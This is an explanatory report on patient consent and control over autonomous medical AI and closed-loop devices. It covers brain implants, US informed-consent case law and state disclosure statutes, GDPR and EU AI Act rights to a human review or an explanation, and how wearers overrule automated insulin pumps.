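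Records are useful even to people who feel fully in control. *Consent in flux* describes interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a computer or robotic arm. They tended to experience the device's successful actions as their own and to blame themselves for its errors. After a wrong command, one user got cross at not having concentrated properly. A person who mistakes the machine's errors for their own has no reason to ask for a repair or a different device.

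Patients can take the decision back without having a veto over every dose or pulse. Kiener and Douglas treat an influence that is hard to resist as a warning sign of lost autonomy rather than proof of it. They imagine a student whose implant makes him feel tired when more studying would bring on a seizure. He can hardly resist the urge to rest, but resting serves his own goal of staying well. He still needs a way to end the arrangement, however. Kiener and Douglas cite a 1993 Canadian judgment, *Ciarlariello v Schacter*, under which the right to consent includes the right to stop a procedure.

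This condition is hardest to meet for patients who lose capacity. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* discusses chatbots that patients could appoint to make medical decisions once they can no longer make their own. The patient could set the goal in advance and might leave detailed instructions, but would be unable to dismiss the chatbot by the time it acted. A named person would need the power to dismiss it for them.

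### What people with brain implants report

Some of the most direct evidence on whether people feel in control of such devices comes from small interview studies. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, a program learned each person's patterns, and a handheld unit displayed the risk of a seizure. The implant gave no treatment, so the patient decided whether to take medication or move somewhere safe.

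Four of the six patients felt more in control or more confident. One ignored the device and carried on as before. The sixth felt she had no control. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending between seizures that she didn't have it, but couldn't do that with a device that was "always beeping and always red". She felt ill all the time and became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

Her case suggests that keeping a human in the loop does not always protect autonomy. The machine made no treatment decisions for her, but she found the constant information unbearable. Maya's stealth mode might have suited her better. A later paper on the same trial, *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018), treats being kept in the loop as both a benefit and a source of risk.

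Feeling in control can also be misleading. The most enthusiastic patient told the interviewers she could do everything she wanted and nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues classify this as a possibly distorted view of her abilities and caution that interviews can't establish whether such impressions are accurate. An implant that forecasts seizures well makes baking and showering safer, as she reported, but one that forecasts them badly might make a patient just as confident for a while.

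*Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Klein and colleagues interviewed 15 people with conventional brain stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about a hypothetical closed-loop version, which would adjust itself. Some participants welcomed the idea, while others were ambivalent or opposed to it in principle. Some hoped it would help them express themselves better, but others feared that it would distort their sense of self, or that people would hold the device responsible for the participants' actions. Participants also doubted that they could understand the risks well enough to consent.

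Reports from people who have closed-loop treatment are less alarming. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) covers 12 patients and their caregivers at one American centre. The patients' implants detect abnormal brain activity and respond with stimulation. Participants generally didn't think the implant had changed the patient's personality or self-perception. They valued the recorded data, which gave patients and clinicians a common way of talking about the illness. These findings only partly address the worry about autonomy, because an implant could leave a patient's personality unchanged and still limit their control over treatment.

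In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients spent two weeks on continuous stimulation and two weeks on stimulation that adjusted itself to their brain signals. Overall well-being was better on the self-adjusting kind, and six of the eight chose to keep it. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so hope may have improved their ratings. But they had tried both treatments and could go back, so their choice is a better test of whether patients will delegate treatment decisions to a device than asking them about an imaginary one.

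Patients may find it easier to govern their own care when a device treats movement than when it treats mood. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 57% of the researchers interviewed had concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One of them suggested that patients see a tremor as a fault in the body but regard their mood as part of who they are. An implant that adjusts mood also influences the mood in which the patient judges the treatment, a problem that a Parkinson's patient doesn't face when deciding whether a steadier hand is worth having.

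## What must patients be told, and can they insist on a human?

American law usually doesn't require doctors to tell patients that software helped choose a treatment. The law is less settled when the software makes the decision itself, because judges developed the rules on consent with human doctors in mind. Several states now require notice that AI is in use, though in Texas the notice can be a link to a web page. Patients can often refuse the AI, but that rarely obliges anyone to provide a human instead.

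### Two legal tests for disclosure

American states divide roughly evenly between two tests for what a doctor must tell a patient before treatment, as Cohen (2020) explains in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The older test, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. The newer test requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. It comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. The court held that doctors must disclose "material" risks, meaning those that would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position when deciding about the treatment.

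The doctor-based test is hard to apply to a new technology because doctors haven't settled on what to tell patients about it. If most of them say nothing about AI, the law could end up not requiring them to disclose it.

Under either test, a patient who wasn't told about a risk can get damages only by showing that it came about and that they, or a sensible person in their position, would have refused if they had known. Suppose IDx-DR clears a woman who has retinopathy, and she loses some of her sight before the next year's test. She would have to show that she would have gone to an eye specialist if the clinic had told her how often the software misses the disease. That would be difficult because many people with diabetes skip their eye exams. In some states she would have no claim, because they require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

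### How American case law applies to AI

Case law had not addressed medical AI when Cohen wrote, so Cohen reasoned from older disputes. The comparison least favourable to patients treats AI as one more influence on the doctor's thinking. A surgeon choosing a technique may draw on a half-remembered lecture, a journal article and the last 30 patients, and nobody expects the surgeon to list them. Cohen concludes that a doctor who doesn't mention AI generally hasn't breached the law of informed consent.

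Doctors can explain a journal article but not why a trained model recommended surgery. Cohen argues that this difference doesn't by itself mean they must tell patients about the model, since they already recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works. Patients would certainly want to know if their doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, because there is no good reason to trust its answer. A regulator's review can give doctors the reason they need to trust a model, as it does for most drugs.

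Other cases help patients more. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated while he was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required doctors to get consent before letting someone who isn't a doctor perform significant parts of an operation. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor planned to develop a cell line from a patient's spleen cells, and the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that could affect their judgement. A hospital that adopts software mainly to save money has a somewhat similar conflict of interest.

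Cohen thinks a claim would be more plausible if the patient asked about AI and received a misleading answer, if the software was opaque or played an outsized part in the decision, or if the hospital used it to cut costs. If judges or legislators wanted to extend the law, Cohen would have them start with cases where hospital policy or an insurer's rules prevent doctors from disregarding the software, and cases where doctors have no good reason to believe it is accurate.

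Autonomous systems fit these exceptions better than they fit the general rule. Cohen considers the comparison with *Perna* strongest when software completely replaces the doctor. This happens when a GP refers a patient to a dermatologist and DERM discharges the patient before any dermatologist has looked at the mole. An American court might still treat such a case differently, because *Perna* concerned surgery, and consent claims about diagnosis are rare.

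There may also be no doctor to sue. Courts have generally placed the duty to obtain consent on the physician, not the hospital. *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012) is an exception. A Utah hospital used a portable ventilator that was on site for a sales demonstration, the machine failed, and a child died. The state's Court of Appeals held that hospitals have their own duty to obtain consent before using unfamiliar equipment. The decision has had little influence so far, but its reasoning suits a clinic where software makes the diagnosis.

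### What do patients want to know?

If the legal test is what a reasonable patient would want to know, surveys of patients are relevant. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI in their care. The share who wanted to be told was 81% for a diagnosis or the analysis of a scan, 72% for note-taking, 64% for prescription refills and 56% for scheduling. The refill question was about ordering refills from a pharmacy, so it probably understates how many people would want to know that software had decided whether they should keep taking the drug.

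Most respondents (63%) also wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. But the survey did not measure whether people would have turned down a test or treatment after learning about the AI, which a court would need to know. Cohen suggests giving people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI, then comparing their decisions. Even that experiment wouldn't settle the legal question, because calling a patient "reasonable" is partly a judgement about what people ought to care about.

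One of Cohen's exceptions applies only if the patient asks about AI, which few are in a position to do. In the Pew survey, 46% weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Among the 16% who knew one had, about a fifth said they understood its use very or extremely well.

Telling patients that AI is involved in their care may reassure them less than supporters of disclosure expect. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) commissioned a national survey in which 51% of respondents said AI made them trust health care less and 12% said it made them trust it more. More than 80% said their trust would rise if there were clear accountability measures. CHAI concluded that disclosure can reduce trust if patients aren't also told who oversees the system and who is accountable for it.

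### The case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians do nothing wrong by not telling patients they use AI, even if telling them might sometimes be better. One argument for disclosure is that AI brings risks, such as bias or poor performance in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix unreliable software or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility away from the people who could remove it. Hatherley adds that doctors don't warn patients about their own biases either.

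Another argument is that AI use is material because many patients would change their decisions if they knew about it. Hatherley repeats Cohen's comparison with lectures and journals, and adds that some patient preferences don't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, for example, many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay, but the doctor wouldn't be obliged to tell them.

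Hatherley also answers the worry about software with built-in values much as Watson's defenders did, by pointing out that the clinician still decides. Textbooks contain value judgements too, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks they have read.

These replies are fairly persuasive about the tools Hatherley has in mind, which support a clinician's decision and don't change after approval. Much of the reasoning fails when no clinician decides. Unlike a journal article, an autonomous system can discharge a patient, so it does more than influence somebody's judgement. Hatherley also points out that research has found distrust of algorithms, but not of doctors who use them. This distinction doesn't help when the patient gets the algorithm's decision directly.

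Parts of Hatherley's argument still hold. Hospitals shouldn't use consent forms to excuse unsafe software, whoever makes the decision, and prejudice against computers may not create a duty to tell patients about them. But patients can have practical reasons for wanting to know. Someone whom DERM has discharged needs to know that no dermatologist saw the mole, because that affects how closely they watch it and whether they ask for another opinion. This reason would hold even if the software were as accurate as a dermatologist. Hatherley's argument is therefore a reasonable defence for a doctor who consults a risk score without mentioning it, but a weak one for a service that doesn't tell patients that nobody reviews the software's decision.

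### How long does standing consent last?

An insulin pump that calculated a dose every five minutes would do so 288 times a day under one standing consent. The patient can't approve each dose, but they can consent to a goal, limits on what the device may do, its known risks and a way to stop it. A dose within those limits needs no new permission, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The agreement becomes doubtful when the device changes. In *Perna*, the court accepted that a group practice may tell patients that any of its doctors might operate, and that a patient may agree to the whole group. A patient could similarly agree to future versions of a program if the clinic explained what might change. That agreement would cover a bug fix, or an update that made the program more accurate at the same task. It wouldn't cover an update that made an insulin pump target a lower average glucose but caused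 more frequent lows, because patients who accepted the old trade-off might reject the new one.

Removing a human check is also a reason to ask patients for consent again, even if the software stays the same. NHS England suggests that hospitals consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first and move to autonomous use later. A patient who agreed to DERM with a clinician's check and returns with another mole hasn't agreed to autonomous use. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, recommend that institutions reassess a language model's performance after material changes to the model, the data or clinical guidance. Institutions could use the same reassessment to identify when existing patients need new information.

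Patients change too. Pregnancy, kidney disease or a new drug may put someone outside the group on which the maker tested the device. A patient's reasons for accepting treatment can also stop applying. Sal, the cancer patient who wanted to live until her grandchild's birth, might not want to continue chemotherapy afterwards.

A patient with advanced dementia can't renew consent, and their failure to object isn't agreement. They need to decide what should happen to the device while they still can, together with the person they have named to make decisions for them.

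It would be reasonable to renew consent in these circumstances:

- An update changes the device's goal, its limits or its known risks.
- A clinician stops reviewing its decisions.
- The patient's health changes in a way that affects how well it works or how much harm an error could do.
- The patient is likely to lose capacity.
- A clearly better alternative becomes available.

A conversation at a routine appointment, perhaps once a year, would pick up changes that neither the maker nor the patient had reported. Asking for consent much more often could backfire, since people who get a request with every minor update will soon accept without reading.

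### Testing the Cicero Institute's scripts

Some legislators want the law to specify the wording of these disclosures. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill revised in August 2026, would have states license AI services as health care providers. Before that revision, Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced bills based on the institute's model, but both legislative sessions ended without the bills passing, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

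Under the model bill, a supervised service must tell patients that AI will "generate and execute" a diagnosis or treatment plan while a licensed human can intervene. Patients may request human review, "which may incur additional costs or time." A fully autonomous service must get patients to acknowledge that it "does not include routine human clinical oversight" and that they may seek care from a human provider at any time. An autonomous service with a provisional licence must also warn patients that the law may limit some of the damages they could claim.

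A patient deciding whether to accept such a service would want to know at least the following.

| Question | Script for supervised services | Script for fully autonomous services |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | AI, with a human able to intervene | AI, without routine human oversight |
| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | No information | No information |
| What happens if it fails? | No information | No information |
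| How can the patient stop it? | By requesting a review, but no way to stop it is given | By going to a human provider, but no way to cancel an order is given |
| Who pays for harm? | No information | A warning about limited damages, under a provisional licence only |
| What does the human alternative cost? | Possibly more money or time, with no amounts | No information |

The scripts are clear about who decides, but they leave out error rates that companies could easily supply. The bill requires regulators to publish safety benchmarks, which may include false negatives and results for different groups, and companies to report their performance every year. Cohen suggests that doctors might need to warn patients whose group is underrepresented in a system's training data. A patient with dark skin, for example, would not learn from either script whether a skin cancer program works for them.

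Patients are also promised less as the software becomes more independent. The bill's summary refers to preserving their "right to human review," but only the script for supervised software offers it. Patients of a fully autonomous service may go to another provider, an option they already had.

The bill's financial provisions are harder on patients than the scripts suggest. Companies must carry malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists. However, during the provisional period, which normally lasts at least two years, the bill caps non-economic damages, such as those for pain or loss of sight. The cap excludes lost earnings, medical bills and cases of gross negligence. If the software wrongly clears a retired man who then goes blind, much of his claim could fall under the cap because he has no earnings to lose. Supervised services with provisional licences get the same cap,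 but the bill doesn't require them to warn patients about it.

A company qualifies for the cap only if it has substantially complied with the bill, including its consent rules. Hatherley warned that disclosure could become a way to avoid accountability, and under this bill, a patient's acknowledgement would help limit what the company owes them.

The bill doesn't require new consent after an update either. Companies must keep a record of each version of their software for two years, so that regulators can reconstruct a decision, but they don't have to tell patients when the version changes.

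People skip long forms, which is a reason to keep the scripts short. One bill can't contain the figures for every service, but it could require companies to add their own. A hospital using DERM could then give patients a notice that takes less than a minute to read. It could say that software will decide whether they see a dermatologist, that on the company's figures about one in 220 people it clears has skin cancer, and that a clinician also checks pictures of black or brown skin because there is little evidence for those skin tones. It could also say that they should go back to their GP if the mole changes, how long they would wait to see a dermatologist instead, and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

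### Disclosure laws already in force

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so American disclosure rules come mostly from the states.

Under Senate Bill 1188, one of two Texas laws on the subject, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they disclose it and review the records it creates, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* lists penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation.

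Texas's House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients in plain language about the use of AI by the date of the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The statute, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), doesn't require them to explain what the AI does or how often it is wrong, or to repeat the notice after an update. Patients can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the law, and a provider that corrects a violation within 60 days of a warning avoids a lawsuit. The law defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides, so it is unclear whether a company that sold diagnoses by software alone would have to give this notice.

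California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, takes a more promising approach. When a clinic uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information, it must label the message as AI-generated and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. But the law covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to IDx-DR or an insulin pump. Utah similarly requires doctors to disclose generative AI in "high-risk" interactions such as personalised medical advice.

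In 2026, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 that became law, in 22 states. Many concern chatbots or insurers. Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. Maine requires therapists who use AI on recorded sessions to explain its purpose and what will happen to the data, then get the client's consent. Rhode Island and Colorado also require consent for some uses of AI in therapy.

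Colorado has narrowed its general AI law. Companies can usually meet the notice requirement by posting a notice on a public website, and the law exempts FDA-regulated devices and, for most purposes, health care providers covered by federal privacy rules. The law therefore doesn't require a clinic to tell patients that IDx-DR, not a doctor, examined their retinas, although a Colorado therapist needs written consent before AI transcribes a session.

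### The right to refuse AI

A capable patient can refuse a treatment for any reason, but it is less clear whether they can refuse AI and still get a diagnosis. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons are that doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it, that AI can be biased or opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about its effects on society, such as a monopoly gaining control of diagnosis.

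Hatherley distinguishes a weak right, to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by AI, from a strong right, to refuse any use of AI in either. Hatherley rejects the strong right, arguing that rational concerns about AI don't establish it, just as long-standing rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers restrict treatment to control costs, give people no right to refuse that. Under a strong right, hospitals might also have to keep duplicate equipment once manufacturers build AI into ordinary scanners. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, supports the right but doesn't base it on rational concerns, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

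These objections barely weaken the case for the weak right, which is the relevant one for autonomous systems. Letting a patient have a human make the final decision doesn't require the hospital to remove software from its X-ray machines or anyone to assess the patient's reasons.

Offering a human review may also add little work where a service already employs clinicians. Of the 10,000 people with urgent skin referrals in the earlier calculation, DERM would send 6,034 to a dermatologist and give 3,966 a benign result. In the study reported at the European dermatology congress, 86% of patients accepted an autonomous decision. If 14% of the 10,000 asked for a dermatologist instead, and DERM would have given them benign results at the same rate as the rest, dermatologists would have about 555 more cases to read, an increase of about 9%.

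Cohen raises the more difficult objection that if AI produced better results across the board, patients would have no more claim to the older method than to a diagnostic test that doctors abandoned years ago. This is persuasive where the software is clearly better. But the evidence on DERM suggests that it is at best roughly as good as dermatologists, so a patient who prefers a dermatologist isn't demanding inferior care.

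Temsah and colleagues argue that patients have a strong claim to keep unwanted technology away from their data and from important decisions about them. They think patients have a weaker claim to extra staff or equipment, and conclude that a hospital doesn't necessarily have to run a complete non-AI service for those who refuse AI. However, they are writing about language models supervised by a clinician, and don't think these models should make final decisions on their own.

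British law leaves a similar gap. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients can refuse treatment because they distrust AI, but may not be able to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. Clinicians have traditionally decided how laboratories do this work.

A second opinion might be easier to provide than a separate service. Ploug and Holm (2022) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that patients should have a right to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a physician. An independent program might catch some errors cheaply, but it wouldn't satisfy a patient who wants to talk to a person.

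### European rights to a human and an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving patients a right to insist on a human. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A result that ended an urgent cancer referral would probably have such an effect. The article allows exceptions, but for decisions that use health data it requires either the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Someone who consents still has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

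The word "solely" limits this protection, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a clinician genuinely reviews each result. Under European regulators' guidance, token human involvement doesn't count, but automation bias may lead even a sincere reviewer to defer too readily to the AI. Article 22 also doesn't specify how qualified the human must be or how quickly they must respond. A patient who wanted to be examined might only have someone look again at the same photograph.

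The GDPR is a data protection law, and *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights that would add this right and a right to meaningful human contact.

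Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a human decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

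Article 86 doesn't cover most of the systems patients are likely to encounter. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services. Diagnostic software and insulin pumps generally count as high-risk because they are medical devices, not because of Annex III, so Article 86 doesn't cover them. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a commentary led by Ploug that calls for rights specific to AI diagnosis and treatment planning, including the rights to an explanation, to a second opinion and to withdraw consent.

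### When the human option is dearer, slower or absent

A legal right to refuse AI care is of little use to a patient who can't get a human clinician instead. Suppose a clinic offers a free AI eye test but charges $150 to see a specialist. A patient who can't afford the $150 can decline the test but will probably go unexamined. Someone with a suspicious mole may be able to wait for a dermatologist, but the delay could be dangerous if the mole is a melanoma.

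Some places have no human clinician for patients to choose. The Cicero Institute's bill would let AI services exceed any geographic or volume limits on them for certain patients with a physician's referral or attestation, including those who can't see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. These patients would have to give informed consent. They may benefit a great deal, since a fairly accurate program can be much better than no care. But their consent shows only that they preferred the software to no care, so a company shouldn't cite it as evidence that patients prefer AI to doctors.

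The human alternative may also get worse over time. Temsah and colleagues warn that patients who opt out could receive slower or less well-supported care, and that clinicians who rely on AI may lose skills. Cohen considers a future in which hardly any doctor will diagnose without AI. Patients could then refuse AI only by going without a diagnosis.

Health services could make it easier to refuse AI without having clinicians repeat all of the software's work. They could offer free human review when software ends a patient's access to a specialist, and publish the waiting time for that review. If no clinician is available, they should say so before asking for consent. Human review can't work the same way for closed-loop treatment, because no clinician could calculate an insulin dose every few minutes. A person with diabetes who refuses automation has to do much of that work themselves.

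## How does a person with diabetes overrule an automated insulin pump?

On most automated insulin pumps, the wearer can overrule the software by taking an extra dose or switching to manual mode, in which the pump delivers insulin at rates the wearer and a clinician chose. The iLet has no manual mode and doesn't accept extra doses, so its wearer can do little more than change the glucose target, pause the insulin or disconnect. No pump can remove insulin already in the body, and stopping a pump for long is dangerous.

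### The loop, step by step

The Omnipod 5 is a small pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 System Technical User Guide for iPhone* (2024) describes what happens every five minutes in its automatic mode:

1. A glucose sensor on the body sends a reading to the Pod.
2. Software on the Pod forecasts the wearer's glucose 60 minutes ahead, using the reading, its recent trend and the insulin that is still working.
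3. The software compares the forecast with the wearer's target and adjusts a baseline rate of insulin up or down. It recalculates the baseline at each Pod change from the wearer's recent daily totals.
4. The Pod delivers the result as a tiny dose, or delivers nothing.

If the baseline is 0.6 units an hour, for example, each five-minute dose starts at 0.05 units. The Pod always withholds insulin when the last reading was below 60 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre). The software also sets a maximum automatic dose based on the wearer's recent insulin use, and the wearer can't change it.

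The wearer still has to request a dose for each meal. Switching off the phone that controls the Pod doesn't stop the insulin, because the software runs on the Pod itself.

### How the control methods differ

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes three main ways to calculate the dose. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control bases it on how far glucose is from the target now, how far and how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the body to forecast glucose, then picks the insulin rate with the best predicted result. Fuzzy logic, which is less common, applies rules that imitate an experienced clinician's reasoning, such as giving more insulin when glucose is high and still rising.

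Suppose a wearer took a dose of insulin for lunch 20 minutes ago, and their glucose is now 180 mg/dL and rising. A basic PID controller responds to the high reading and may add insulin. A predictive controller accounts for the lunch dose that has yet to take effect, so it may add little or none. Insulin delivered under the skin works slowly, and *Diabetes Technology* cites this delay as one reason researchers came to prefer predictive controllers.

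Forecasts can still be wrong, for instance when the wearer decides to go for a run. *Coming of age* explains that many algorithms therefore include separate safety limits, which cap the delivery rate or the amount of insulin active in the body, or stop delivery when glucose is low or falling.

### What the wearer can change

The Omnipod 5 and the iLet give the wearer very different amounts of control. The table draws on their makers' guides and on a comparison of five systems by the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, July 2026).

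| Action | Omnipod 5 | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Change the glucose target | 100 to 150 mg/dL in steps of 10 (100 in the US only) | 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL |
| Announce a meal | Enter grams of carbohydrate | Choose the usual amount, more or less |
| Take an extra dose | Yes | No |
| Reduce insulin for exercise | Activity feature, for 1 to 24 hours | No exercise setting |
| Pause all insulin | Only in manual mode, for up to 2 hours | Yes, with a reminder to restart |
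| Return to manual mode | Yes | No |
| Change the automatic baseline rate | No | No |

An Omnipod 5 wearer can take more insulin than the software would give by adding a manual dose while automatic mode continues. Reducing insulin is harder. The wearer can't cancel one of the automatic doses given every five minutes, but the Activity feature raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL and roughly halves automatic insulin. To counter insulin that is already working, the wearer has to eat carbohydrate. ADCES recommends 5 to 10 grams for mildly low glucose instead of the traditional 15, because the pump will already have cut its delivery and a bigger snack could send glucose too high.

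Some settings don't affect a pump's automatic doses, which could easily mislead a wearer. On the Omnipod 5, these include the manual background rates and the correction factor (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose). Both settings do affect automatic doses on Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. MiniMed's 780G pump doesn't let wearers change the meal dose it calculates. The other pumps with dose calculators do, although the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists advises against changing it in most cases.

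The iLet has almost nothing to adjust. Nobody can enter background rates, carbohydrate ratios or insulin sensitivity, according to Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System*. The wearer can cancel a meal dose during delivery. An optional passcode blocks meal announcements and settings while automatic dosing continues. That makes sense for a six-year-old, but an adult who didn't know the code would lose most of their control.

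### When the pump leaves automatic mode by itself

Pumps can't keep adjusting insulin to glucose without sensor readings. After 20 minutes without them, the Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode and delivers either the manual rate for that time of day or the software's own baseline, whichever is lower. The t:slim X2 returns to its manual rates after 20 minutes and resumes automation when readings return. The 780G first delivers a fixed rate calculated by its algorithm, then switches to manual mode if the wearer doesn't enter a fingerstick reading in time.

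The iLet has no manual rates to fall back on. If its sensor fails, the wearer must enter fingerstick readings when the device prompts them. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System Quick Reference Guide*, this can continue for up to 48 hours in the first week of use and up to 72 hours in later weeks. The iLet then stops all dosing, and the wearer has to inject insulin until a sensor is working again. The iLet displays recent daily doses, which can help them work out how much to inject.

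A pump may also return control to the wearer when its doses aren't having the expected effect. The Omnipod 5 used to display an alarm after it had withheld insulin, or delivered the maximum, for too long. The wearer had to check their glucose and spend at least five minutes in manual mode. Fierce Biotech reports that an update reached US users in June 2026. Insulet says wearers now get a request to check their glucose but stay in automatic mode, and the pump keeps correcting prolonged highs. The update reduces interruptions but removes a forced check that could reveal a faulty sensor.

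### Why stopping the pump is dangerous

A pump wearer who stops the insulin without replacing it can develop ketoacidosis. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat for fuel and produces acids called ketones, which can build up to a fatal level. People who inject insulin usually take a long-acting kind that provides some protection if they miss a dose. Pump wearers lack this protection because pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin.

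These figures are an illustration, not dosing advice. Suppose a wearer has 4 units of active insulin when they stop the pump, and that insulin wears off evenly over four hours. (Real insulin wears off along a curve.) The last column shows what would happen if the pump had kept delivering 1 unit an hour.

| Hours after stopping | Active insulin left | If delivery had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 units | 4 units |
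| 1 | 3 units | 3.9 units |
| 2 | 2 units | 3.5 units |
| 3 | 1 unit | 2.9 units |
| 4 | 0 units | 2 units |
| 6 | 0 units | 2 units |

Stopping the pump does little for someone whose glucose is already too low. Three-quarters of the insulin it has delivered is still active an hour later, so they need sugar. After four hours with the pump off, they have no insulin left and their glucose is too high. Restarting the pump won't lower it right away, because new insulin takes time to work.

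A two-hour pause, the longest the Omnipod 5 allows, would leave this wearer with 2 units of active insulin. When the pause ends, delivery stays off and the pump beeps every 15 minutes until the wearer restarts it. In manual mode, the wearer can also set the background rate to zero for up to 12 hours, after which delivery resumes automatically. In the example, the full 12 hours would include eight with no active insulin unless the wearer took separate doses.

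Insulin delivery can also stop without anyone choosing it. In Beta Bionics' laboratory tests, a blocked tube typically took two and a half to three hours to set off an alert when the iLet was delivering 1 unit an hour, and more than a day at 0.1 units an hour. Wearers therefore can't rely on the alarm alone. ADCES advises them to test for ketones and replace the tubing set if unexplained high glucose lasts more than two hours. Beta Bionics tells iLet wearers to carry rapid-acting and long-acting insulin, with syringes or pens.

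### What the trials found

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* summarises the iLet's pivotal trial, published in 2022, which randomly assigned 161 adults to the iLet or their usual care for 13 weeks. The iLet increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. Among 165 children and teenagers who followed the same protocol, the gain was 10 points. Time below range did not differ significantly in either age group.

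Trials of this size provide little evidence about ketoacidosis. Together, the 326 participants contributed about 80 person-years. If 2 in 100 people developed ketoacidosis each year, there would be only one or two cases across both groups.

The Omnipod 5's pivotal study had no control group. Its 240 participants spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then three months in automatic mode. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in teenagers and adults. The median time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, was 0.23% of the day in children and 0.17% in the older group, or two to three minutes. However, Insulet excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis or a severe low (one that requires someone else's help) in the previous six months, and those people were probably the most likely to have another.

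Newer trials include groups that the early ones left out. Tandem Diabetes Care reports that in CIRCUIT, a randomised trial published in October 2025, pregnant women using its Control-IQ software spent about three more hours a day in the tighter glucose range recommended for pregnancy. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that time in the target glucose range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

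Researchers have also tested systems that don't need meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis had glucose levels in the target range 52.8% of the time with a fully automatic system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One person had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automatic period, while the algorithm wasn't running.

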